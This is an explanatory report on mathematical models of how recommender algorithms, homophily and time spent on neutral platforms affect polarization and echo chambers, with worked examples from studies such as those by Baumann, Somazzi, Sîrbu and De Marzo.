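The effect of a ranking rule also depends on the follow network. Morini and colleagues simulated 1,000 users for 30 days on a fixed network and had them react to posts at random, so posts did not differ in quality. When the software ranked all posts by popularity, a few posts got most of the attention, largely regardless of how many ties their authors had. When it reserved up to 60 percent of the feed for posts from followed accounts and ranked those by popularity, more posts circulated, but attention shifted towards authors who already had many ties.

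The simulated users in Morini and colleagues' model have no opinions, so the simulation can't show camps forming. But if ties in a real network mostly stay within parties, ranking the whole platform by popularity should tend to show both parties the same popular accounts, while ranking only followed accounts should show each party its own. In the 2023 Twitter data, ranking made the two parties' feeds slightly more alike, which fits the first prediction. The effect may depend on the size of the network, however. In Morini and colleagues' larger simulations, with up to 10,000 users, the follow network no longer reduced the concentration of attention.

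The arrangement of people's contacts also mattered a great deal in an older model, described in *Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation* (2019). Filtering could make polarization worse, but solid blocs of opinion did not form easily where contacts weren't clustered.

*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the network to widen what people see. In the paper's model, an ordinary recommender looks for posts closest to the user's own opinion. The proposed recommender looks for posts closest to the average opinion of the user and everyone within d steps of her in the network. Suppose Ines is at 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the three people she follows are at 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2. The proposed recommender looks for posts near 0.6 when d = 0 and near 0.3 when d = 1.

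The researchers tested this with 600 simulated users and 50 authors, who gradually adjusted their posts to suit their audiences. At d = 0, users formed distinct clusters around authors. At d = 6, the clusters faded, but users saw posts much further from their own views, which lowers satisfaction in the model. At d = 3, the clustering fell sharply while satisfaction stayed high. Results were similar on a real Facebook network of 4,039 people, but the researchers had no data on those people's opinions, so they assigned similar opinions to members of the same community.

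The best value of d probably wouldn't carry over to a large platform. About 11 people influenced each simulated user, so three steps could lead to as many as 1,463 people, more than twice the simulated population. Many of those paths lead to the same people, but the average at d = 3 probably still covered much of the population. Suppose Ines were on a platform of millions where 92 percent of ties stay within a party. If ties mix in the same proportion at every step, about 80 percent of the people three steps away would still be in her party. The software would show her somewhat milder posts, mostly from her own party.

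The trade-off between satisfaction and variety also depends on people being happiest with posts they agree with. They may be, but X users engaged more with content they disagreed with, so a platform that ranks by engagement wouldn't necessarily start from d = 0.

### Measuring an echo chamber

Researchers can look for echo chambers in real data by comparing each user's political leaning with the average leaning of their contacts. Cinelli and colleagues did this in *The echo chamber effect on social media* (2021), using more than 100 million pieces of content on controversial topics from Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab, a small platform popular with the American right.

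The researchers estimated a user's leaning from the content the user posted or responded to. For example, if Ines shares three articles from outlets that score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, where positive numbers mean right-leaning, her leaning is 0.4. If her four contacts have leanings of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1, their average is 0.35. Each user is then a point on a chart, with the user's own leaning on one axis and the contacts' average on the other. If political leaning had no effect on who connects with whom, the contacts' average would be much the same for all users. In a network with two echo chambers, the points cluster in two opposite corners, one for left-leaning users with left-leaning contacts and one for right-leaning users with right-leaning contacts.

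Facebook and Twitter each had two such clusters. Reddit had one on the left, and Gab had one on the right. Gab users mostly had contacts who agreed with them, but Gab was an echo platform, so their isolation could come from platform sorting without any homophily in their ties. The E–I index has the same problem because it doesn't account for the mix of users on a platform. Where 95 percent of users vote one way, someone in the majority who follows others at random will have about 95 percent of her ties with allies, an index of about −0.9. To tell whether users prefer like-minded contacts, researchers have to compare their contacts with the mix of people available on the platform.

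The platforms are also hard to compare because a tie meant a follow on Twitter but a reply on Reddit, and people reply to opponents they would never follow. The data are several years old, and feeds now contain many posts by strangers. A measure based on ties misses these posts, so it could place a user deep in an echo chamber even if half the political posts in their feed came from opponents.

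## Why a split can last on a single platform

Facebook and Twitter users mostly had contacts who leaned the same way they did, but that doesn't explain why the two camps stay apart. In the oldest models of opinion, people move a little towards everyone they hear from, and a connected population always ends up agreeing. In *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks* (2019), Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues proposed a model in which disagreement can last because opinions affect who meets whom, and each meeting changes opinions. Somazzi and colleagues later extended the model to several platforms, but the single-platform version is simple enough to work through by hand.

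### How one contact changes an opinion

Every user's opinion is a number x, negative on one side of the issue and positive on the other. User i's opinion changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + K Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ tanh(c xⱼ)

The term −xᵢ makes an opinion drift back to zero when nobody reinforces it. The sum runs over all other users j, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if j is influencing i at that moment and 0 otherwise. K is the strength of social interaction, which sets how far one contact can move someone. K might be higher on a platform where people expect politics than on one where they run into it by accident.

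The number c measures how controversial the issue is. At c = 3, a user with a mild opinion of 0.5 has 91 percent of the influence that the most extreme user could have. At c = 0.05, the same user has 2.5 percent.

Users also differ in activity, which is the chance that they post in a given step of the simulation. Activity ranges from 0.01 to 1, but most users are near the bottom, so the average is about 0.04. An active user reaches ten others, each of whom influences the user in return with probability r, usually 0.5. These links last for one step. Steps are short, so an opinion that nobody reinforces loses only 1 percent of its size in each.

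Opinions affect which ten people an active user reaches. The chance of contact is proportional to |xᵢ − xⱼ|^(−β), the same rule as on the platforms in Ines's example. Suppose Ines is at +1 and could meet a peer at +0.5 or one at −1. The second peer is four times as far away (2 versus 0.5), so she meets both equally often at β = 0 but meets the nearer one 4² = 16 times as often at β = 2. Baumann and colleagues use β for both the users' own preferences and the platform's algorithm, so their effects can't be told apart in the model.

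Now suppose K and c are both 3. If the peer at +0.5 influences Ines, her opinion changes by 0.01 × (−1 + 3 × 0.905), from 1 to about 1.017. If the peer at −1 influences her, it falls to about 0.960. With one contact per step, her opinion would move on average to 0.989 at β = 0 and to 1.014 at β = 2.

The peer at +0.5 makes Ines more extreme even though his view is milder than hers, because people on the same side always strengthen each other's opinions in this model. Baumann and colleagues took the idea from research on group polarization, in which people with moderate views become more extreme when they discuss an issue in a group.

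Opinions don't grow forever, because stronger opinions fade faster. If everyone who reaches Ines is firmly on her side, her opinion stops growing once it fades as fast as they strengthen it. At K = 3, this limit is about 1.8 for a user of average activity, 1.4 for the least active users and 16 for the most active, who get far more feedback than anyone else.

### Consensus, radicalization and polarization

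In the basic simulations, opinions start spread between −1 and 1, and the outcome depends on K, c and β. The second row below comes from Baumann and colleagues, and the others come from Somazzi and colleagues' simulations of a single platform.

| K | c | β | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 0 | Consensus near zero |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2 | Consensus near zero |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | One-sided radicalization |
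| 3 | 3 | 2 | Polarization |

Whether opinions fade or grow depends mostly on K and c. When opinions are close to zero, tanh(cx) is roughly cx. With Baumann and colleagues' activity values, a user has about 0.6 contacts per step on average, so contact with people of similar opinion adds about 0.6 × K × c times the opinion, while fading subtracts one times the opinion. Small leanings therefore grow only if 0.6 × K × c is above about 1. It is 0.55 in the first row and 0.09 in the second, so opinions fade. In the last two rows it is 5.5, so small leanings grow into strong ones. The second row has no split despite strong homophily, so in this model connecting similar people doesn't divide them if the issue isn't controversial enough.

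Once opinions can grow, homophily (β) affects whether a split lasts. At β = 0, everyone hears from the same mix of people. If the positive side has slightly more influence, it pushes everyone upwards, which increases its lead until nobody is left on the negative side. At β = 2, users hear mostly from their own side, so each side's opinions grow in their own direction.

Making this platform neutral would therefore end the split without making anyone moderate. If K and c stayed at 3, the whole population would end up with strong opinions of the same sign. People would return to the middle only if their contacts had less influence or the issue became less controversial.

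### Where the two sides come from

The split in the last row occurs only if some opinions start above zero and others below. If every opinion starts above zero, every contact pushes opinions upwards. Fading pulls them down, but it weakens as they approach zero and can't carry them past it, so nobody's opinion becomes negative. Somazzi and colleagues found no settings that polarize such a population. The model can therefore explain how a platform maintains and deepens a disagreement, but not how people came to disagree.

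The sides needn't be equal, though. Baumann and colleagues also tried lopsided starts, including one with opinions spread evenly from −0.1 to 1.9, so that only one user in twenty began on the negative side. The population still polarized and stayed that way. Without homophily, everyone usually ends up on the side that starts ahead, but in one of their runs, chance differences in who contacted whom led everyone to end up negative although most users had started out positive.

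At moderate β, a polarized state can last but eventually collapses into one-sided radicalization. Baumann and colleagues measured how long this took in groups of 250 simulated users, with a thousand runs for each setting. The average time rose at least exponentially with β, until the collapse took too long to simulate.

Strong homophily makes a split last because the camps lose contact as they move apart. If they have settled near +1.8 and −1.8, an opponent is about 3.6 away from Ines, while an ally might be 0.4 away. The opponent is nine times as far, so at β = 2 the ally is 81 times as likely to reach her, compared with 16 times in the earlier example. The model's time units don't correspond to days or years, so we can't use it to predict whether a real split would last a month or a decade.

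### What changes with a different rule of influence

All of this relies on the assumption that allies make each other more extreme. In a bounded confidence model, people instead average their opinions with anyone whose view is close enough and ignore everyone else. *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization* (Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2019) uses a version in which opinions run from 0 to 1, and two people who meet both move to the midpoint if their opinions are at most ε apart. With ε = 0.35, Ines at 0.8 and someone at 0.5 would both move to 0.65, but someone at 0.4 would have no effect on her. Since people only move towards each other, nobody can become more extreme than the most extreme person was at the start.

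Sîrbu and colleagues added algorithmic bias by making people more likely to meet others with similar opinions. Their contact rule is the same as that of Baumann and colleagues, except that Sîrbu and colleagues write γ for β. They ran 100 simulations of 500 people for each setting. At ε = 0.35, everyone ended up in one cluster without bias, but extra clusters began to appear once β reached 1.3. At ε = 0.32 and β = 1.6, the average number of clusters was close to two. When ε was above 0.4, the population always reached agreement eventually.

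Agreement could take a very long time, though. At ε = 0.4, the number of meetings needed grew roughly as e^(β^3.4). By that estimate, agreement would take nearly three times as long at β = 1 as with no bias, and about fifty times as long at β = 1.5. Bias slows agreement because it brings together people who already nearly agree, so each meeting changes very little. Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion polarization*, an earlier version of the paper, reported the slowdown even when people would listen to anyone, and predicted that it would appear in every other model of opinion.

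In a voter model, people hold one of two opinions and copy each other at random. Without any other influence, chance eventually leads everyone to agree. De Marzo, Zaccaria and Castellano (2020), in *Emergence of polarization in a voter model with personalized information*, gave each person a personalised source, a simple stand-in for a recommender system. At each update, the person copies the source with probability λ and another person otherwise, and the source tends to repeat whichever opinion that person has held most often. The population reached agreement sooner than without personalisation when λ was small, but never agreed when λ was large.

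A minority can last if its sources are strong enough. Suppose λ is 0.2 and Ines's source always repeats the minority view. The source pulls her towards the minority with a strength of 0.2, while other people pull her towards the majority with a strength of 0.8 times the majority's lead. The source's pull is stronger as long as the lead is below 0.25, which means a majority of less than 62.5 percent.

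A split also lasts more easily in a large population, because the chance swings that could give one opinion a bigger lead are relatively smaller. When the sources adapt quickly and λ is below one half, De Marzo and colleagues calculate that agreement is possible only in populations of up to about (1 − λ)²/λ⁶ people. This limit is about 810,000 people at λ = 0.1, 10,000 at λ = 0.2 and 230 at λ = 0.35. Iannelli, De Marzo and Castellano extended the model to more than two opinions (*Filter Bubble effect in the multistate voter model*, 2022) and found that the amount of personalisation needed to prevent agreement falls to zero as the population grows.

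Voter models leave out persuasion, and in these versions anybody can copy anybody, so the critical sizes shouldn't be applied to real platforms. The models are still useful as a check because their personalisation does not depend on homophily. Ines's source depends only on her own past, and the people she copies are a random sample of everyone.

### Which conclusions survive

In all three kinds of model, personalisation can keep a population divided that would otherwise have come together, and stronger personalisation generally makes this more likely. The same is true in a model where people never entirely give up their initial opinion. In *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, Chitra and Musco (2019) simulated a platform that adjusts the strength of ties to reduce disagreement between people in contact. In networks taken from Reddit and Twitter, changing 40 percent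 of the total tie strength raised polarization more than fortyfold.

An example with two people shows how reducing disagreement can increase polarization. Suppose they start from +0.5 and −0.5, and each one's opinion is a weighted average of their starting opinion and the other's current one. If both opinions in the average have the same weight, the two people settle at about +0.17 and −0.17. If the platform cuts the weight of the other person's opinion to a fifth of that, they settle at about +0.36 and −0.36. They end up further apart, but Chitra and Musco's measure of disagreement, which multiplies the squared distance between them by the weight of the other person's opinion, falls from 0.111 to 0.102.

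The outcome without personalisation differs between models, which matters to anyone hoping to end a split by removing personalisation. In a bounded confidence model, people meet near the middle if the confidence bound ε is large enough. In Baumann and colleagues' model at K = 3 and c = 3, they all become extreme on one side. In a voter model, they all adopt the same opinion, and chance determines which one.

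Population size also has opposite effects in different models. In Sîrbu and colleagues' simulations of 100 to 1,000 people, small populations broke into clusters more easily, while in the voter models only small populations reliably reach agreement.

The effect of uneven starting opinions also differs between models. *Social Learning under Platform Influence* (Candogan, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) models two groups who influence each other while a platform shows left-leaning people left-leaning news and right-leaning people right-leaning news. If one group starts far to the right and the other moderately to the left, both end up on the right. The groups are the same size and the strength of their influence on each other is fixed, so the group with the more extreme opinions keeps pulling the other towards its side. Groups that start far apart but equally far from the middle tend to stay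 divided. In Baumann and colleagues' model, by contrast, a small minority could survive a lopsided start, probably because homophily shields it from the majority.

Even the conclusion that the models share may not hold on real networks. *Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments* reports a simulation of a bounded confidence model with algorithmically biased contact and a mass media source. The simulation started from the contacts and opinions of Italian Twitter users who argued about footballers taking the knee at Euro 2020. That network was already polarized, and the algorithmic bias reduced the polarization. This is only one debate, but it suggests that results for populations in which anyone can meet anyone may not carry over.

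### Matching the models to real people

Starnini and colleagues distinguish calibration (estimating a model's settings from data) from validation (testing its predictions). Baumann and colleagues did a little of both. They compared their model with Twitter debates about abortion, Obamacare and gun control, each with about 1,800 to 4,800 users. Like the simulated users, the real ones fell into two groups with mostly like-minded contacts, and the most active users held the most extreme opinions.

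The comparison is encouraging but loose. Baumann and colleagues set r to 0.65 because they had measured values between 0.61 and 0.69, but they chose K, c and β without estimating them. They also used different values for different patterns. K was 2 for the link between activity and opinion, 2.5 for the echo chambers and 3 for the spread of opinions, and β was 1 or 2.

To estimate β, researchers would have to measure how contact declines as the difference in opinion grows. The closest attempt is *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks* (Luan, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026), which uses replies about politics on Reddit, replies about Covid on Twitter, and follows among Twitter users who discussed contentious topics. It compares each network with versions that have randomly reshuffled contacts.

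People's contacts were closer to them in opinion than chance would predict, though this homophily looks modest among people who reply to each other. On Reddit, 55 to 58 percent of users were closer on average to their contacts than in the reshuffled networks, where 50 percent would mean no effect. The figure was generally above 60 percent in the Twitter follow networks, which fits the idea that people are choosier about whom they follow than about whom they reply to.

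Luan and colleagues didn't estimate β, because contact didn't consistently decrease as the distance between people's opinions grew. In some of the data, people had the most contact with others whose views were some distance from their own, possibly because many replies are arguments. β describes how often people interact, but the data only record whether two people ever did. The data also don't show whether a user avoided opponents or the algorithm hid them.

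The experiments in which Twitter users followed back allies about three times as often as opponents show how much is missing. If an opponent is four times as far from a user as an ally is, a three-to-one preference implies a β of about 0.8. If the opponent is ten times as far, β is about 0.5, and if only one and a half times as far, it is about 2.7. The answer depends on what counts as twice as far apart on immigration, and no survey scale can settle that. (A follow isn't the same thing as a contact in the model, either.)

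K and c are also hard to tell apart. When opinions are near zero, only their product matters, so an uncontroversial issue with influential contacts looks the same as a controversial one with less influential contacts. When opinions are strong, tanh is close to its limit and c hardly matters. To separate the two, researchers would have to watch opinions grow from mild to strong and know who influenced whom along the way.

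Estimates of a model's settings can be wrong even with perfect records, and real platforms provide far less information. In *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model*, Borile, Lenti and colleagues (2025) generated data from a bounded confidence model and tried to recover its settings, knowing everyone's starting opinion and which meetings had changed people's minds. They could recover ε almost exactly. Their estimates of how far people move in each meeting were 10 to 15 percent too high, because only meetings that change minds carry information about this, and such meetings are more common when opinions are converging quickly. When they estimated both settings together, quite different combinations sometimes fitted the data almost equally well.

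Predicting how opinions change is a harder test for a model. In *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026) tested four models, two of them of the bounded confidence type, on six questions from the European Social Survey, including British attitudes to immigration. They chose questions on which opinion had shifted noticeably between 2002 and 2024. They calibrated each model on the earlier survey rounds, used it to predict later ones, and compared its predictions with a forecast of no change.

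None of the models consistently beat that forecast. In most cases, calibration effectively switched the model off, for example by setting ε so low that nobody influenced anybody. The method seems sound, since it worked on artificial data from three of the four models. Baumann and colleagues' model was not among the four, and the survey samples different people in each round, so it tracks changes in national opinion but not in individuals' opinions. Still, it is a poor sign for the whole approach if models of social influence predict best when that influence is set to zero.

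It also suggests a simpler explanation, that a split might last because people rarely change their minds. Baumann and colleagues' model rules this out by assuming that an opinion fades as soon as nobody reinforces it. If Ines's homophilic platform closed and nothing replaced it, then in the model her view of immigration would drift towards neutral, and so would her opponents'. If people mostly keep their opinions, both camps would stay where they were.

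## How much time on a neutral platform dissolves a split

In Baumann and colleagues' model, a split can last on a single platform because each camp hears mostly from its own members. Somazzi and colleagues added a second, neutral platform that connects users regardless of opinion. The split often survived as users spent more time there. The amount of time on the neutral platform needed to end a split depends mainly on how strongly users influence each other on the two platforms. A split can also end in one-sided radicalization.

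### Two platforms and fixed time shares

In the two-platform model, user i's opinion changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + K₁ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ⁽¹⁾ tanh(c xⱼ) + K₂ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ⁽²⁾ tanh(c xⱼ)

This is the single-platform equation with a separate sum for each platform. The first sum covers the people who influence the user on platform 1, and the second covers those on platform 2. Each platform has its own K and β, but the user has the same opinion on both.

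Somazzi and colleagues suggest, for example, that K is lower on Facebook than on Twitter, where users read more political news.

In each step of the simulation, each of the 800 users reads on one platform, and a few also post. The program picks each user's platform at random, with the time shares ρ₁ and ρ₂ as probabilities. It picks separately for reading and posting, so a user can post on one platform and read on the other in the same step. A post reaches only users reading on the same platform. If ρ₂ is one third, about a third of a user's contacts therefore happen on platform 2. All users have the same fixed time shares, although in another version of the model they choose their own.

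Somazzi and colleagues set K₁ and β₁ to 0 on the neutral platform, β₂ to 3 on the homophilic one, and c to 3. They varied K₂ and the share of time spent on the neutral platform, and plotted where the population ended up. To tell the outcomes apart, they measured how spread out the final opinions were, how far their average was from zero, and how many users were on the same side.

Three outcomes appeared. Where K₂ was too small to make up for the time people spent elsewhere, opinions faded to a consensus near zero. Where K₂ was large enough, the population stayed polarized, in some cases with users spending more than half their time on the neutral platform. The third outcome was one-sided radicalization. Somazzi and colleagues explain that opinions first moved towards zero, where they came to share a sign, and then grew more extreme together.

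### A neutral platform without influence

K₁ is 0 in this diagram, so the first sum in the equation disappears and nothing that happens on the neutral platform changes anyone's opinion. Ines's forty minutes of neutral video have the same effect on her view of immigration as forty minutes offline.

So the diagram shows how far people would have to cut their time on the homophilic platform before a split collapsed. It doesn't show what regular contact with opponents on a neutral platform would do. Somazzi and colleagues deliberately made platform 1 represent a platform with little political content, so it is a better model of a site for cooking videos than of a site where people of every opinion argue about immigration.

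The effect of neutral minutes also depends on whether they replace time on the other platform. The model holds a user's total activity constant, so each minute added on one platform is taken from the other. But Somazzi and colleagues acknowledge that real people's daily time on social media rose steadily between 2012 and 2023. If Ines added an hour of neutral video and kept her twenty minutes on the homophilic platform, her time share there would fall from a third to a sixth, but she would have as many contacts there as before. With K₁ at 0, the extra hour wouldn't change her opinion.

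### Two camps worked out by hand

Replacing the 800 users with two equal camps, one at opinion +x and the other at −x, makes it easier to find where the outcome changes. The simplification is this report's own and does not appear in Somazzi and colleagues' paper, so its numbers are a guide to how the model behaves and not a substitute for the simulations.

Suppose that d people on average are influencing each user at any moment, and that a fraction h of them belong to the user's own camp. This fraction is h₁ on platform 1 and h₂ on platform 2. On a neutral platform with two equal camps, h is 0.5. Each ally adds a push of K tanh(cx) and each opponent cancels one ally, as in the model of friend suggestions. A platform's pushes therefore add up in proportion to 2h − 1, and the camp's opinion changes at the rate

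dx/dt = −x + S tanh(cx), where S = d [ρ₁K₁(2h₁ − 1) + ρ₂K₂(2h₂ − 1)]

If everyone is on the same side, all contacts push the same way and h no longer matters:

dx/dt = −x + D tanh(cx), where D = d [ρ₁K₁ + ρ₂K₂]

S measures how much more influence allies have than opponents, and D measures everyone's combined influence. As on a single platform, small leanings have to grow faster than they fade, so a split can grow from small differences only if cS is above 1, and a one-sided state exists only if cD is above 1.

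A split also has to survive random drift. Suppose both camps drift upwards by a small amount u, so that one camp's opinion becomes slightly stronger and the other's slightly weaker. Each contact, whether ally or opponent, then pushes upwards by an extra K·c·sech²(cx)·u, where sech² is the slope of the tanh curve. All contacts together add cD·sech²(cx)·u, while fading removes u. The drift therefore dies out if cD·sech²(cx) is below 1, and otherwise it grows until everyone is on the same side. The tanh curve is steep near zero and almost flat at strong opinions, so camps that are far apart resist drift much better than camps that are close together.

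If d = 1, c = 3, K₂ = 3 and h₂ = 0.9, with K₁ = 0 as in the diagram, then D is 3ρ₂ and S is 2.4ρ₂.

- A one-sided state exists if 9ρ₂ is above 1, so if ρ₂ is above 0.111.
- A split exists if 7.2ρ₂ is above 1, so if ρ₂ is above 0.139.
- The split withstands drift if ρ₂ is above about 0.155. At that point the camps stand at ±0.20 and cD·sech²(cx) is 0.996, just low enough.

If people spend all their time on the homophilic platform, the two camps stand at ±2.40. The camps stand at ±1.20 when people spend half their time there, and at ±0.70 when they spend 30 percent. Below about 15.5 percent, only a one-sided state remains, and below 11.1 percent, opinions fade to zero. The split therefore ends when people spend about 85 percent of their time on the neutral platform, and everyone returns to the middle at 89 percent.

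When everyone spends a third of their time on the homophilic platform, as Ines does, the camps stand at ±0.79. They would last unless everyone spent less than about nine minutes of each hour there. If Ines alone cut her share to 10 percent, her opinion would settle at about 0.24, which is milder but still on the same side, and the camps would stay where they were.

The two-camp version also explains the one-sided outcome in Somazzi and colleagues' diagram. When opinions are near zero, a leaning shared by the whole population grows at the rate cD − 1, and a difference between the camps grows at the rate cS − 1. At ρ₂ = 0.13, cD is 1.17 and cS is 0.94, so the shared leaning grows while the difference fades. D is larger than S whenever people have any contact with opponents, so the shared leaning has the higher growth rate near zero.

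These percentages are not estimates for real platforms. They assume that d is 1, but in the simulations it is about 0.6, and only the product of d and K matters. With K₂ still at 3, the lower d raises the smallest ρ₂ that sustains a split from 0.155 to about 0.25, and the ρ₂ below which opinions fade to zero from 0.11 to 0.18. Out of an hour a day, the split would then survive forty minutes on the neutral platform but not fifty. With a larger K₂, the split survives more neutral time. If d is 1, it survives when ρ₂K₂ is above about 0.46, so it lasts through 50 percent neutral time if K₂ is above 0.93 and through 90 percent if K₂ is above 4.6.

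### When people on the neutral platform influence each other

If K₁ is 1 instead, people on the neutral platform influence each other a third as strongly as on the homophilic one. Half of each user's contacts there are allies and half are opponents, so their influences cancel. S doesn't change, and for any given ρ₂ the camps hold the same opinions as before. Meeting more opponents doesn't make anyone more moderate, as long as the two sides are evenly matched.

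The neutral platform makes the balance between the two camps easier to upset. Suppose ρ₂ is 0.2, so the camps stand at ±0.40, and chance moves everyone up by 0.1, to 0.5 and −0.3. The positive camp then has more influence per person, 0.905 against 0.716. With K₁ = 0, both camps start to move back down, at rates of 0.054 and 0.032. With K₁ = 1, everyone also hears both sides equally on the neutral platform. Because the positive side is stronger, this adds an upward push of 0.076 to both camps. They move up at rates of 0.021 and 0.043, and the imbalance grows until the negative camp disappears.

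This makes the split end sooner, but in a different way:

| K₁ | The split lasts if ρ₂ is above | What happens below that |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.155 | One-sided down to 0.111, then near zero |
| 0.3 | 0.182 | One-sided down to 0.012, then near zero |
| 1 | 0.215 | One-sided |
| 3 | 0.260 | One-sided |
| 10 | 0.320 | One-sided |

The first two rows differ most in the last column. Somazzi and colleagues' diagram shows opinions returning to the middle at K₁ = 0. A neutral platform with a tenth of the influence of the homophilic one almost removes this return, and at K₁ = 1 the return disappears. The one-sided opinions at K₁ = 1 are also strong: at ρ₂ = 0.2, everyone ends up at 1.40 or everyone at −1.40, compared with about 0.35 in the one-sided state at K₁ = 0 and ρ₂ = 0.15.

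Raising K₁ further helps little. When the neutral platform has ten times as much influence, people need to spend 68 percent of their time on it to end the split, instead of 78.5 percent. When ρ₂ is that high, the camps hold strong opinions, and a small drift hardly changes how much anyone influences others.

Randomly chosen contacts can also work within a single platform. *Depolarization of echo chambers by random dynamical nudge* (2021) reports that giving each simulated user some random input from the whole network stopped echo chambers from forming and broke up existing ones. This fits the table, which is also a reason to check whether the whole population has moved to one side once the echo chambers are gone.

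### The same equations for two fixed groups

Gajewski, Sienkiewicz and Hołyst (2021), in *Transitions between polarisation and radicalisation in a temporal bi-layer echo chambers model*, arrived at equations of the same form from a different starting point. Each of the two layers in their model is a group of people, such as a party, rather than a platform. People contact others at random, regardless of opinion, and influence between the groups is δ times as strong as influence within them. If δ is 1/9, a person gets nine tenths of all influence from their own group, as with h = 0.9 in the two-camp version.

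The groups started on opposite sides. As δ increased, their average opinions moved gradually closer, then suddenly jumped to the same side at a critical value. The condition for this jump is the same as for common drift. With c = 10 and the paper's other settings, the formula gives a jump at δ ≈ 0.49, so the groups stay on opposite sides until the other side has about half as much influence on people as their own.

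People who left the homophilic platform long enough for their groups to merge wouldn't split again if they returned to their old habits. Gajewski and colleagues found that lowering δ to zero after the merger left both groups on the same side. The groups separated again only if influence between them became negative, and they pushed each other away as strongly as they had attracted each other when they merged. In the two-camp version, too, a one-sided state survives any increase in ρ₂ once it is reached.

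Gajewski and colleagues also compared their formulas with simulations of 1,000 people. The formulas predicted the kind of change correctly, but the gap between the predicted and simulated points at which it happened grew with stronger settings. The 0.155 and 0.215 above rest on the same kind of averaging, so they are probably somewhat off too.

Another result from Gajewski and colleagues is relevant to echo platforms, where even a neutral algorithm shows people one-sided content. They model this kind of influence as a constant push on one group. In one example, a group that would stand at 0.29 on its own switches to the other side once an opposing push reaches about 0.08. Under a weaker push, the group becomes slightly milder but stays on its side. They note that the switch is so sudden that it may be hard to react in time.

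### What a fixed share of allies leaves out

A fixed h suits contacts that don't depend on what people currently think, such as relatives or fellow party members. On Somazzi and colleagues' homophilic platform, h₂ depends on β₂ and on how far apart people's opinions are. With β₂ = 3, a user whose opponents are about 2.1 times as far away in opinion as allies meets nine allies for each opponent. With β₂ = 2 and the same distances, the user meets 4.3 allies for each opponent, so h₂ is about 0.81.

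The time on the homophilic platform needed to sustain a split depends strongly on h₂. With K₁ = 0 and the other settings as before, the split lasts if ρ₂ is above 0.155 at h₂ = 0.9, 0.22 at h₂ = 0.81 and 0.30 at h₂ = 0.75. At h₂ = 0.6 it can't last even if people spend all their time on the homophilic platform. When Somazzi and colleagues redrew their diagram with β₂ = 2, the polarized region shrank, as the two-camp version predicts.

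Fixing h introduces less error than one might expect while the camps are far apart, because the contact rule depends only on the ratios between distances. If people spend less time on the platform and everybody's opinion shrinks by half, all the distances shrink by half too, and each user is as likely as before to meet an ally. The approximation is worse near the threshold, where many opinions are close to zero. Someone with an opinion of almost zero is about equally far from both camps, so β hardly affects whom that person meets. These mild users can drift from one camp to the other, which a model with two solid blocs does not allow. The threshold in the simulations is therefore probably higher than the calculated one, so less neutral time would be enough to dissolve the split.

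Chance also plays a larger part in the simulations. In the two-camp version, a split that withstands small drifts lasts for ever, but in Baumann and colleagues' simulations it eventually collapses, sometimes only after a very long time. So near the threshold, whether a simulation counts as polarized can depend on how long it runs.

Both versions share a more basic assumption, that opinions fade to zero without contact. Somazzi and colleagues point out that television and radio could change this. These outlets reach many people and hardly change their own position, so each person's opinion might relax towards its own point instead of zero. If one camp relaxed to 0.3 and the other to −0.3, then with K₁ = 0 a mild split would survive even if nobody used the homophilic platform. Time on a neutral platform could reduce the split only to that level.

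A model by Hata, Lambiotte and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Collective Opinion through Social Network Intervention*, lets contact between the camps depend on distance and can still be solved by hand. Users ignore anyone whose opinion differs from theirs by more than a fixed tolerance. In effect, h is 1 while the camps are further apart than the tolerance and drops to 0.5 as soon as they are closer. A split can last if

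κ tanh(c × tolerance / 2) > tolerance

where κ is the overall strength of influence, combining K with the number of ties. In their main simulations of 400 users, κ was about 1, c was 3 and the tolerance was 0.7. The left side comes to 0.78, so the split lasted.

They then reduced everybody's influence by 20 percent for a limited time, which lowered the left side to 0.63. The camps moved closer together, began to hear each other, and merged into a population mostly on one side, which stayed there after influence returned to its original strength. According to the formula, a cut of about 11 percent would have been enough. A platform could make such a cut by hiding some posts from followers, but in this model people would get the same effect by spending a fifth of their time on a platform with no political influence.

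Hata and colleagues couldn't undo the result by temporarily raising influence between users. They had to push people's opinions directly, as a propaganda campaign might. They could also choose in advance which side would win. When they cut influence among people on the positive side by 20 percent and all other influence by 10 percent, the population ended up negative, and the same method worked in a simulation on a real network of Twitter followers. So if one camp is quicker to spend time on a neutral platform, its members reinforce each other less, and their opinion may be the one that disappears. The simulated users never react against opposing views, though, and Hata and colleagues mention that real people sometimes do.

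### Merging and switching when people average

The threshold for ρ₂ exists because allies strengthen each other's opinions. If people only average what they hear, the amount of time they spend on a neutral platform hardly matters. In *Coordination Games on Multiplex Networks*, Shiu and Naghizadeh (2026) studied two platforms with the same users, who repeatedly adopt a weighted average of their contacts' opinions.

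In the merged version, users hear from both platforms at once, and each platform has a weight. If either platform alone would lead everyone to agree, the combination does too, however small that platform's weight, so even a minute a day on a neutral platform would eventually end any split. The final opinion lies between the ones the two platforms would have produced separately.

How soon a split dissolves depends on how the connections on the two platforms combine. Suppose five people stand in a ring and listen only to their two neighbours on the first platform, and only to the other two on the second. On either platform alone, each round of averaging leaves up to 81 percent of the disagreement, so it can take about 22 rounds to get down to 1 percent. If each person listens to both platforms equally, each round leaves at most 25 percent, and four rounds are enough.

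Adding a platform can also slow agreement. In one of Shiu and Naghizadeh's examples, 68 percent of the disagreement remains after each round on one platform and 53 percent on the other, but 69 percent remains when the two are combined. They prove that the combination can't be slower than the slower platform if each person's ties have the same total weight on both. The slowdown arises when someone is central on one platform and marginal on the other.

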